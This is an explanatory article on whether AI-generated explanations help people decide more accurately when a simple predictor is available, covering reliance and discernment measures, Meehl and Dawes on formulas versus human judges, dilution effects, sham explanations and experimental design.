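# AI-generated explanations and human accuracy when a simple predictor is available

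## What is compared when an explanation is added to a prediction?

Explainable AI is research into ways of showing people why a machine learning model produced a particular output. Much of the interest in it comes from decisions that people make with the help of a model's predictions. For example, a bank's model might predict that a borrower will default, and a loan officer then decides whether to approve the loan. The model is sometimes wrong, and researchers have hoped that explaining its predictions would help the officer recognize when.

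The question arises even when the model is simple. A simple predictor is anything that gives an answer a person could follow without judgement, such as a formula, a base rate (the share of past cases that turned out a certain way) or the bare output of a model. Such predictors have often matched or beaten human judges. A person who has one can therefore fail either by doing no better than they would have done unaided or by doing worse than the predictor alone.

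### One student and four accuracies

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked people recruited online to judge from short records whether real secondary-school students had passed or failed a course. One record describes a 17-year-old whose parents both finished high school. The student studies five to ten hours a week, has never failed a class, wants to go to university, drinks very little at weekends and has been absent twice. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o returned "Pass" for this record, followed by four paragraphs of reasons, including that the student had never failed a class, wanted to continue studying and attended regularly.

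Suppose that a model of this kind is right about 75% of such students. (GPT-4o was right about 67 to 69% of the student records, and 72 to 76% of the records in a companion task about people's incomes.) There are then four accuracies to measure:

- Person alone: a participant reads the record and decides, with no prediction in sight.
- Predictor alone: the accuracy that comes from always following the model, which is 75%.
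- Prediction alone: a participant reads the record, sees the bare "Pass" and decides.
- Prediction with explanation: a participant reads the record, sees "Pass" and the reasons for it, and decides.

The terms "predictor alone" and "prediction alone" are easy to confuse. "Predictor alone" involves no human decision, while "prediction alone" is an experimental condition in which people make decisions.

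An explanation helps if people who see it decide more accurately than people who see only the prediction. This is different from people beating the predictor, which means their decisions are more accurate than the predictor's 75%. Either can be true while the other is false.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed eight earlier experiments whose results seemed to favour explanations. In all eight, people assisted by a model were no more accurate than the model alone. In one experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, accuracy was 51.1% for unaided people, 74.6% for people with the model's help and 87.0% for the model alone. In another, on guessing people's income bracket, the figures were 65%, 73% and 75%.

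Another problem with crediting explanations for the rise from 51.1% to 74.6% is that the assisted people also received predictions, which could account for the entire rise. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that reveals the prediction and the explanation at different stages, so that their effects can be measured separately.

People who see a model's prediction can also outperform the model without the explanation measurably improving their accuracy. In their own experiment on beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues chose reviews on which the model would be about as accurate as the participants. Unaided people judged 82% of the reviews correctly, and the model judged 84% correctly. People who saw the model's prediction with a confidence score reached 89%. Those who also saw the words that had most influenced the model reached 88%, a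 difference well within chance.

The better the predictor, the more its accuracy alone matters as a comparison. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that this has become the critical comparison because models now outperform experts at some tasks. It cites a study of lung cancer on CT scans in which experienced radiologists were right about 60% of the time and an AI system 80%. A doctor whose accuracy rose from 60% to 70% with the system's help would have improved a great deal but would still be less accurate than the system alone. The article does not conclude that doctors should be removed from the decision, because a human is often legally responsible for it and removing the human rules out doing better than the system alone.

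Averages hide some variation between people. In the study by Marusich and colleagues, 24 of the 80 people who saw only the model's predictions were more accurate than those predictions, as were 25 of the 80 who also saw neutrally worded reasons. But each person judged only twenty students or incomes, so some would have beaten the model by luck alone.

### What counts as an explanation

Feature-based explanations show which inputs affected the prediction, and by how much. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gave people judging loan applications an importance score for each of six facts about the loan and the borrower, scaled to add up to 100%. These scores were global, meaning they described the model as a whole, while the highlighted words in the beer reviews were local, meaning they explained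 one prediction at a time.

Rule-based explanations state an if-then condition that separates the prediction from its alternative. Example-based explanations show similar cases, or cases from the training data that influenced the output. Predicted outcomes, which interested Jakubik and colleagues most, give the expected result of each choice, such as the profit in dollars from granting the loan and from refusing it. A rationale is a prose explanation, now usually written by a language model, such as GPT-4o's four paragraphs on the student.

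Most of these formats present evidence for the answer the model has already given, but some participants in Bansal and colleagues' study also saw the strongest evidence for the runner-up answer highlighted. How an explanation looks is a separate question from what information it can add to the prediction.

### Reliance and discernment

Reliance is the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the prediction. An override is a final answer that differs from the prediction. Over-reliance means following a wrong prediction, and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one.

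How often people rely on a model is a poor guide to how accurate their decisions are. Jakubik and colleagues give the example of a model that is right in two thirds of cases and a person who follows it in two thirds of cases. If the person overrides exactly the wrong predictions, every decision is correct. Only a third are correct if all the overrides fall on right predictions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) similarly criticizes experiments that measure only how often people agree with the model, because someone can score well merely by accepting everything from an accurate system.

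Discernment is how much more often a person relies on the prediction when it is right than when it is wrong. A teacher who accepts 80% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones has a discernment of 20 percentage points, while one who accepts 80% of both has none, even if she reads the records carefully. Designers hope for complementary performance, in which the person and predictor together are more accurate than either alone. This is a stricter standard than beating the predictor.

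Not all researchers define these terms the same way. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person first gave the right answer, then saw wrong advice and switched. If the person's first answer already matches the advice, the case is not used to measure reliance. This has some appeal, because a participant who would have said "pass" anyway has not really relied on the model's "Pass", although a simple count of matches would treat it as reliance. The experiment in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) allows this kind of measurement because participants answered twice. They predicted whether a university student would graduate or drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, in some cases with an explanation, and then answered again.

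The drawback is that somebody has to collect the first answer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, object that many real decisions have no such step, and that people may stay too close to their first answer. The dispute can be set aside when calculating accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the final answers.

### How reliance turns into accuracy

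In a task with two possible answers, such as pass or fail, a person can end up right only by following a correct prediction or overriding a wrong one. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) defines appropriate reliance as doing either of these and notes that this measure is the same as decision accuracy.

Write p for the predictor's accuracy, c for the person's reliance when the prediction is right and w for their reliance when it is wrong. Right predictions make up a share p of all cases and the person follows a share c of those, which contributes p·c correct decisions. Wrong predictions make up the remaining 1 − p. The person overrides a share 1 − w of those, and with only two answers available every such override lands on the correct one. Therefore:

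accuracy = p·c + (1 − p)(1 − w)

The last step doesn't hold when a question has more than two possible answers. Bansal and colleagues also used law-school admission questions with four options, where a person can correctly reject the model's choice and still pick another wrong one. For such questions, the second term must be multiplied by the share of these correct rejections in which the person picks the right answer.

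The person beats the predictor when this accuracy is greater than p. Subtracting p·c from both sides leaves (1 − p)(1 − w) > p(1 − c). On the left are the errors that the person repairs and on the right the errors that the person introduces, so the condition amounts to saying that more than half of the overrides must be right. Dividing gives the threshold in terms of the person's habits:

(1 − w) / (1 − c) > p / (1 − p)

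At p = 0.75 the right-hand side is 3, so the person has to be more than three times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one. At p = 0.95 the right-hand side is 19.

Suppose two teachers use the 75% model. The wary teacher often overrides it, following 80% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. The shrewd teacher follows 90% of the right predictions and 60% of the wrong ones. Both then receive explanations with the model's predictions and become more inclined to accept its predictions.

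| | Reliance when right (c) | Reliance when wrong (w) | Discernment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary teacher, prediction alone | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Wary teacher, with explanation | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Shrewd teacher, prediction alone | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 77.5% |
| Shrewd teacher, with explanation | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 76% |

The wary teacher's accuracy rises by five points because she follows both right and wrong predictions ten points more often, and right predictions are three times as common. She is no better than before at telling them apart. An experimenter could truthfully report that the explanation raised accuracy, but the school would have had the same 75% by following the model without asking anyone.

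The explanation makes the shrewd teacher less accurate. He accepts a few more right predictions, which adds 2.25 points to his accuracy, and many more wrong ones, which subtracts 3.75. His lead over the predictor shrinks from 2.5 points to 1. So the explanation hurts the person who improves on the predictor, even though it "helps" the one who adds nothing to it.

The identity can be rearranged to separate the two influences. With r for overall reliance and d for discernment (c − w), it becomes:

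accuracy = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·r + 2p(1 − p)·d

At p = 0.75, accuracy is 0.25 + 0.5r + 0.375d. Raising reliance by ten percentage points while holding discernment constant therefore raises accuracy by five points, and the same increase in discernment with reliance held constant raises it by 3.75. If an experiment reports only accuracy, readers cannot tell whether a change came from reliance or discernment.

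Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical explanations for a model that is right 70% of the time. Both raise people's accuracy from 50% to 60%. The first cuts reliance from 50% to 30%, and every prediction people still follow is correct. The second raises reliance to 90%, and every remaining override is a mistake. It is hard to believe that anyone who saw both patterns would consider the explanations equally good, even though they lead to the same accuracy.

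When d is zero, a person cannot tell right predictions from wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues show that such a person's expected accuracy rises linearly with reliance and never exceeds the predictor's. With a 70% model, someone who follows 70% of its predictions at random will be right 58% of the time on average. The same researchers find that at a reliance of 2p − 1 or lower (50% or lower for the 75% model), even a person who chooses perfectly which predictions to override cannot beat the predictor, because they override too many correct ones.

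Participants are sometimes worse than chance at choosing which predictions to override. Schoeffer and colleagues applied their algebra to an earlier experiment with static and interactive explanations, in which the model was right about 67% of the time. With static explanations, participants overrode about fourteen predictions in every hundred, four correctly and ten incorrectly. They followed about 85% of the right predictions and 87% of the wrong ones, so their discernment was slightly negative, and their accuracy was 61.5%. The rearranged formula shows that they would have been more accurate if they had deferred more often, even without understanding anything better.

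This becomes more pronounced as predictors improve. At p = 0.95, the formula is 0.05 + 0.9r + 0.095d, so ten more points of reliance raise accuracy by nine points, while ten more points of discernment raise it by less than one. With a predictor that good, almost any explanation that persuades people to stop overriding it will look helpful, whether or not it says anything sensible about the case.

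## Why did simple formulas beat people who knew more?

Psychologists compared human judges with simple predictors decades before explainable AI existed. The usual starting point is Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Suppose a clinic has a patient's test scores, life history and interview ratings, and somebody has to predict how the patient will fare. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, by Grove and Meehl, distinguishes two ways of combining such facts. In the clinical method, a person thinks them over, sometimes with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure, such as an equation, produces the prediction.

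Meehl had few studies, but he concluded that they strongly favoured statistical prediction. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a later assessment of his work, credits him with making the question central to applied psychology.

William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies in *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000) and found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than those of human judges. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies, and the human judges were substantially better in 6 to 16%. In a later preface to his book, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the share of studies favouring the clinician lower, at no more than 5%.

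"Beat" is slightly too strong, because in many of the studies the two methods roughly tied, and a 10% advantage isn't enormous. But a tie is still a poor result for clinicians, who cost far more than an equation and whose judgement should have added something to it.

### How crude can a formula be?

The formulas did not need good weights to beat people. A linear model is a weighted sum of its inputs, and a proper linear model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) examines improper models, whose weights are chosen by a worse method, such as intuition, a random draw or weighting every input equally.

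He compared them by their validity, which is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A validity of 0 means that the predictions do not rise or fall with the outcomes at all, and 1 means that they line up perfectly. These are the average validities for four of the tasks he reviewed:

| Prediction | Human judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best-fitting weights, tested on new cases |
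|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Only the sizes of the weights were random. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan put all the inputs on a common scale and gave each weight the correct sign, so that a better test score always raised the predicted grade. They then drew the sizes ten thousand times for each task. The average random formula still did better than the average judge in all four tasks, although only just for the psychiatric patients. In a fifth task, in which people estimated values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses, the judges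 and the random weights tied at 0.84, while equal weights reached 0.97.

A model of a judge is an equation that imitates the judge's predictions without using the actual outcomes. These models predicted better than the judges they imitated. Dawes and others had explained this by saying that judges apply sound principles inconsistently, while an equation applies them the same way every time. Random weights undermine that explanation, because they did about as well as the judges' own weights. The judges knew whether each input should raise or lower the prediction, but their views about how much each one mattered seem to have added very little.

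The exact weights matter little because different weights can produce similar totals. If one admissions officer counts test scores double and another counts past grades double, their totals will correlate at 0.80 even when scores and grades are completely unrelated among the applicants, and more strongly when applicants with good scores also tend to have good grades. Dawes calls this a "flat maximum", meaning that weights some distance from the best ones give nearly the same predictions. Weights that closely fit a small sample also reflect accidents of that sample. Dawes estimates that it takes 15 or 20 past cases per input before fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights do.

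People are much better at choosing what to look at than at combining what they see into a judgment. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded the features they saw and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived, but an equation using the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival.

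This also held for professionals with money at stake in their ordinary work. In another study that Dawes discusses, 43 loan officers tried to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt within three years. On average, they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities, used alone, classified 80% correctly, and only nine of the officers did better.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The judges of students' grades were students themselves, not admissions officers. The 0.19 comes from a real admissions committee, but it is based on only 23 students, all of whom had been admitted. Applicants admitted through the same selection tend to be similar, which makes them hard to rank, though the formulas faced this difficulty as well.

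A more important limit is that most of these judges saw the same facts as the formula. Dawes claimed that nobody had shown clinical judgement to be superior when both methods used the same inputs, so a person with additional information might still do better.

### Adding an interview to a grade average

Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested how additional information affected people's predictions. They paid 76 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University to predict another student's grade point average (GPA) for a particular semester. Each participant learned the student's age, subject, year and course schedule, and then interviewed the student for twenty minutes. After the interview, the experimenters revealed the student's earlier GPA and said that it was, by itself, the best statistical predictor of grades at that university, and the participant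 then made a prediction. Sixty-eight of the participants also predicted the GPA of a second student, whom they had not interviewed, from the same kinds of background facts and that student's earlier GPA.

Predicting that every student would repeat their earlier GPA had a validity of 0.65. Participants' own predictions had a validity of 0.61 for students they had not met, but only 0.31 for students they had interviewed. In both cases they knew the student's earlier GPA, and the experimenters had told them how strongly it predicted later GPA.

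The interviews took three forms. In the natural form, participants could ask anything they liked. In the accurate form, they could ask only questions with two possible answers, such as yes or no, and the student answered truthfully. The random form began the same way, but after a break halfway through, the student secretly stopped answering truthfully and instead said yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no if they didn't. The student would then answer yes to "Do you like early classes?" and no to "Do you like your classes?"

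None of these conversations broke down. Validity was 0.42 after random interviews, 0.20 after accurate ones and 0.29 after natural ones, but these differences were within chance. Participants also rated, from 1 to 4, how much they agreed that the interview had given them valuable information for the prediction. The average was 3.31 after random answers and 3.00 after truthful ones. This difference is also too small to show that random answers are more informative, but participants clearly didn't notice that they contained no information. Dana and colleagues use the term "sensemaking" for an interviewer's ability to form a coherent impression from nearly any set of answers.

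The harm did not appear in a follow-up, in which 64 other students watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. Their validity was nearly the same with an interview (0.28) as without one (0.26). Earlier GPA was a much weaker predictor for this group of interviewees, at 0.37, so there was less accuracy to lose. When the researchers combined the two experiments, interviews still reduced validity overall. But the first experiment involved only seven semester GPAs and the second only eight, so one student with an unusual semester could shift the results quite a lot. Participants also always made the prediction without an interview last, when they had already had some practice.

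People did not expect these results. Dana and colleagues described the first experiment to another 169 students and asked which kind of interview they would want if they had to predict as accurately as possible. More than half ranked "no interview" last, and 57% preferred an interview with random answers to none.

### Two ways in which useless details do harm

One possible harm is that people give the useless details some weight. Suppose that a useful cue has validity r, and that a person adds an irrelevant cue to it with weight k. Both cues are on the same standard scale, so k = 1 means that the irrelevant cue counts as much as the useful one. The irrelevant cue has no correlation with the outcome or with the useful cue. It therefore leaves the covariance between the person's judgements and the outcome (how far they move together, before any adjustment for scale) at r. But it makes the judgements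 more variable, raising their variance from 1 to 1 + k². A correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the outcome's is 1, so:

validity = r / √(1 + k²)

A cue with a validity of 0.60 falls to 0.59 at k = 0.2, 0.54 at k = 0.5 and 0.42 at k = 1. Because k is squared, a little attention to irrelevant things barely lowers validity, and the loss becomes serious only when the noise approaches the size of the useful cue.

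In the first interview experiment, the impressions people took from the interviews seem to have harmed their predictions about as much as random numbers would have. The predictions correlated with the earlier GPA at between 0.53 and 0.67, depending on the form of the interview. The earlier GPA alone had a validity of 0.65, so if everything else in the predictions had been pure noise, their validity would have been 0.65 multiplied by that correlation, which is between about 0.34 and 0.44. The actual figures were between 0.20 and 0.42. The impressions may have been slightly worse than noise, but groups of about 25 are too small to make much of the shortfall.

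The other harm is the dilution effect, in which people give a useful cue less weight because uninformative details accompany it. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley described it in *The Dilution Effect* (1981). They compared predictions made from informative facts about a person with predictions made from the same facts plus details that other participants had judged uninformative, including snippets from interviews. The added details made the predictions less extreme.

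For example, suppose 90% of students with a strong record pass a course and 30% of students with a weak record do. A teacher who sees only the record gives these two figures. Another teacher also reads about the students' hobbies and home towns, and estimates 75% and 45%. She ranks the students in the same order as the first teacher and makes the same pass-or-fail predictions. But her estimates are badly calibrated, meaning they don't match how often students actually pass. If the school offers tutoring to every student whose chance of passing is below 40%, the second teacher will send nobody.

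This kind of harm does not show up in a correlation, which stays the same when every estimate moves halfway towards the average. Dana and colleagues call the fall in validity they observed "dilution", but uniformly cautious predictions could not have caused that fall, so noise must have been involved. The two harms do compound each other, though. If a person halves the weight on the useful cue and reacts to the noise as before, k doubles.

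Researchers disagree about why dilution happens. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes it partly to the rules of everyday communication. People normally mention things because they are relevant, so a participant who reads about someone's hobbies will assume that the hobbies matter. This assumption is reasonable in everyday life but wrong in the laboratory, where the experimenter has added the hobbies because they don't matter.

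Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue instead that details change a prediction by making the person seem a better or worse example of a category. If people expect engineering students to be good at mathematics, an irrelevant detail that sounds unlike an engineer would weaken that expectation, while one that sounds typical could strengthen it. On this account, extra details need not pull a judgement towards the middle, and an AI rationale that closely fits its prediction might increase the prediction's influence instead of diluting it.

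### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, an equation gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody knows that the professor has just broken his leg. That person should ignore the equation, because the injury will keep the professor at home and broken legs are too rare for the equation to include.

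Almost everyone accepts the broken-leg example, and it is the best reason for keeping a human in the decision. But people also see decisive exceptions where there are none. Dana and colleagues recount Meehl's own reply to the argument, which was that if people were good at spotting the decisive facts that formulas miss, they would be more accurate than the formulas overall, and they usually aren't.

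A small number of false alarms is enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and 20 of its 100 errors involve a real broken leg. Someone who overrides exactly those 20 raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. If the same person also sees a broken leg in 60 ordinary cases and overrides the formula there too, about 55 of those extra overrides replace a right answer with a wrong one. In total, only about 25 of the 80 overrides are correct, and accuracy drops to 87%. The person will probably remember the 20 real broken legs rather than the other overrides.

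Dana and colleagues point out that Meehl's reply wrongly treats all errors as equally bad. An employer might accept several mediocre hires to avoid one disastrous one. If interviews reveal disastrous candidates, they could be worth having even though they make the average prediction worse. This is right in principle, but it requires interviewers who can tell a real warning from a meaningless one. In the follow-up experiment, participants learned that half of the recorded interviews contained random answers and guessed which kind they had watched. Of the 32 who had watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine.

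People are also tempted to treat an ordinary error as a broken leg. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for telling neurosis from psychosis because it made obvious errors, although as far as he knew, nobody had ever found a clinician who did better. Any predictor with a validity well below 1 will produce some answers that look silly, and people who drop it for that reason rarely count the errors made by whatever they use instead.

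### Overrides in hiring and bail

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether overriding a formula succeeds, because the outcomes for rejected people are usually unknown. An employer, for example, never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. Success among the people accepted can also mislead. Dawes describes admissions officers who feel vindicated when a candidate they favoured does well, although the programme itself is responsible for much of that success.

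The Texas legislature once supplied the missing outcomes for a group of rejected applicants. In 1979 it made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more students, whom the school had rejected earlier in the season, largely because of their interviews. Dana and colleagues report that these students did not differ meaningfully from those initially accepted in dropout rates, academic or clinical performance, or honours by the end of medical school and a year of postgraduate training. This is evidence about interviewers' impressions more than about overriding a formula, but impressions of this kind lead people to override formulas.

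*Discretion in Hiring* (2018), by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work and let managers hire against its recommendations. Among managers with similar applicants, those who appeared to overrule the test more often hired workers who left sooner on average. Managers might reasonably care about things other than how long someone stays. But if they had mostly made exceptions because they knew a decisive fact the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have had better results, or at least no worse.

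Bail decisions have the same problem of missing outcomes, since a judge who detains a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang developed statistical methods to get around this. They estimated that 90% of the judges in their setting did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and to react less to highly salient events.

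## How can an experiment show that an explanation helps or harms?

An experimenter can avoid missing outcomes by using cases whose outcomes are already known. The students in Marusich and colleagues' study, for example, had already passed or failed, so the researchers could check every answer.

Judging a single decision by its outcome can still be unfair. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of people deciding whether to take an umbrella after seeing a weather forecast. Taking one can be the right decision even if it stays dry. But this kind of luck affects every group about equally, so accuracy over many decisions is a fair way to compare explanations.

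### Which groups to compare

Suppose a school wants to know whether GPT-4o's explanations help its teachers. It randomly assigns half of them to see predictions alone and the other half to see predictions with explanations. Both groups should judge the same students and see the same predictions, because otherwise a difference in accuracy might come from the predictions. It is easy to change the predictions by mistake with language models, since a prompt that asks for a different explanation can also change the prediction, as happened in one radiology study.

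A puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* had a milder version of the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the predictions for the group that saw written explanations, while another model, DCNet, supplied them for the groups that saw heatmaps or probabilities. The prediction-alone group saw an equal mix of the two models' predictions. The researchers chose puzzles so that 60% of the predictions in each group were right. This made the models equally accurate but did not match the kinds of errors they made, so one model's errors may have been easier to spot.

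The school should also count how often the predictions are right for the students in the experiment. If a model is right 75% of the time overall, its accuracy on 20 randomly chosen students has a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points (√(0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.097), so 65% or 85% would be unsurprising. Teachers who score 78% would beat the predictor if it scored 65% on those students, but not if it scored 85%.

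### Sham explanations

If the teachers who see reasons do better, the content of the reasons may not be the cause. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes an older experiment in which a stranger asked to go first at a library's photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if the stranger gave no reason, 94% if the stranger claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the stranger said "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing.

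A sham explanation looks like an explanation but contains no information about the case. Adding a group that sees one separates the effect of seeing any explanation from the effect of its content. For example, if accuracy is 72% with predictions alone, 75% with a sham and 76% with the real explanation, then three of the four percentage points gained came from the presence of an explanation and one from its content.

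Eiband and colleagues compared real and sham explanations in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose the salad, compared with four of the ten who saw a real explanation and four of the ten who saw a sham. The groups were so small that this difference could be chance. The sham also wasn't completely empty, because it included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

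Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that comparing an explanation with no explanation is too easy a test, because almost any explanation will make users more satisfied. In their chess experiment, the sham explanation was "This move is the most advantageous", which learners already knew because the computer had just recommended the move. The real explanation for the same puzzle was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

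Experimenters can also create sham explanations by shuffling real ones, so that each student's prediction comes with the reasons for another student's. This keeps the length and style the same, but readers may notice that the reasons don't fit. A teacher who reads that a student has never failed a class, next to a record with two failures, will probably trust the model less. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which explanations that went against people's expectations made the model seem less accurate. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), some participants saw randomly generated explanations. Adding an explanation never raised the trust people reported, and it lowered their trust when the classifier was right 97% of the time.

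The choice of sham explanation affects the result. A nonsensical one can make a mediocre explanation look valuable, because the nonsense itself lowers people's accuracy. One that only restates the prediction is closer to neutral.

### Why trust ratings and guessing games are poor substitutes

Many early experiments asked people how much they trusted the model, or had them use the explanation to guess the model's answer, instead of measuring their decisions. The guessing method is called a proxy task. Both methods seem reasonable, since a person who understands a model should be better at using it.

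Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether these measures predict how accurately people make decisions. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food, along with a simulated AI's judgment of whether the fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was correct on 75% of the plates. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI classed as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had detected.

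In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, but 62% said they would rather use the AI that showed similar plates. Another 102 people then made the fat judgements themselves. Among those who saw explanations, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and they also trusted it more.

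But the lists made the AI's mistakes harder to catch. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, people were right 63% of the time with photographs of similar plates and 48% with lists of ingredients. Comparing the photographs sometimes made a mistake obvious, as when the AI took churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

The researchers say this happens because a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people making real decisions can skim or ignore it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one task and two kinds of explanation. It shows that proxy tasks and trust ratings can give the wrong answer about whether an explanation helps, but not how often they do.

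### How often should the predictor be wrong?

The same results show how the share of wrong predictions can decide which explanation wins. When the AI was right, people were right 78% of the time with similar plates and 81% with ingredients. There were only two possible answers, so the accuracy formula p·c + (1 − p)(1 − w) gives the overall accuracy for any predictor, if people behave the same way with it:

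| Share of predictions that are right | Similar plates | Listed ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70.5% | 64.5% |
| 75% | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| 95% | 77.3% | 79.4% |

Similar plates and ingredient lists do equally well when about 83% of the predictions are right. When fewer are right, similar plates do better because they help people catch errors. When more are right, ingredient lists do better because errors are rare and the lists make people slightly more willing to accept right predictions. The three-point difference on right predictions could be due to chance, so the 83% figure is very uncertain.

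In the puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, whether explanations or probabilities led to higher accuracy also depended on how often the predictor was right. People who read the language model's explanations accepted 84.2% of right predictions and corrected 16.2% of wrong ones. People who saw probabilities instead accepted 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. The predictor was right 60% of the time, which gives an overall accuracy of 60.5% with probabilities and 57.0% with explanations. At the same rates of acceptance and correction, the two would be equal if the predictor were right about 72% of the time, and explanations would lead by about one percentage point if it were right 76% of the time. These differences were also within the range expected by chance.

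Experimenters often include more errors than the predictor would normally make, because otherwise participants would see too few to measure over-reliance well. If 80 people each judge 20 cases with a 95% accurate predictor, they see only about 80 wrong predictions in total. If half the predictions are wrong, they see 800. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which every participant sees both correct and incorrect AI advice, so that the researchers can compare the effect of explanations on each.

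When right and wrong predictions are equally common (p = 0.5), however, the formula reduces to 0.5 + 0.5d, where d is discernment, so accuracy doesn't depend on overall reliance. An explanation that persuades people to accept more predictions without changing their discernment will then have no effect on accuracy, although with a good predictor it would raise accuracy a lot. An equal mix is therefore good for measuring discernment but bad for forecasting how accurate people will be in practice.

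Researchers can report human accuracy separately for cases where the predictor is right and cases where it is wrong, as in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). Readers can then estimate overall accuracy for the error rate they expect. The estimate is only approximate, because people who keep seeing mistakes become warier. The surest check is to repeat the experiment with the predictor's natural error rate.

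### Separate groups or one person in stages

An experimenter can show each person the case, then the prediction and then the explanation, asking for an answer each time, instead of comparing separate groups. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance* did this with 27 people and up to 16 puzzles each, and found that the explanations made people more confident without making them more accurate. Accuracy was 37.0% unaided, 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the prediction but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation.

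Differences in skill between people matter much less in this design because each person is compared with themselves. The design also records people's first answers, which some measures of reliance require. One such measure, described in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), is how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

The drawback of a three-stage experiment is that people have already answered twice by the time they see the explanation. Schoeffer and colleagues warn of anchoring, the pull of earlier answers on later ones, which would hide some of the explanation's effect, whether good or bad. The puzzle results are consistent with this. The staged participants had read that the AI was historically right about 76% of the time, but their final accuracy was far below that. When separate groups saw the prediction from the start,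 their accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5%, close to the predictor's 60%. The puzzles differed, though, so anchoring isn't the only possible reason.

Answering before seeing advice can also make people better at using it. Buçinca and colleagues mention an experiment in which people did best when they had to decide for themselves before seeing the recommendation. Someone who has already worked through a case may be able to notice a bad prediction without an explanation, so the explanation has less to add. Results from experiments that ask for an answer first apply most directly to workplaces where people do the same.

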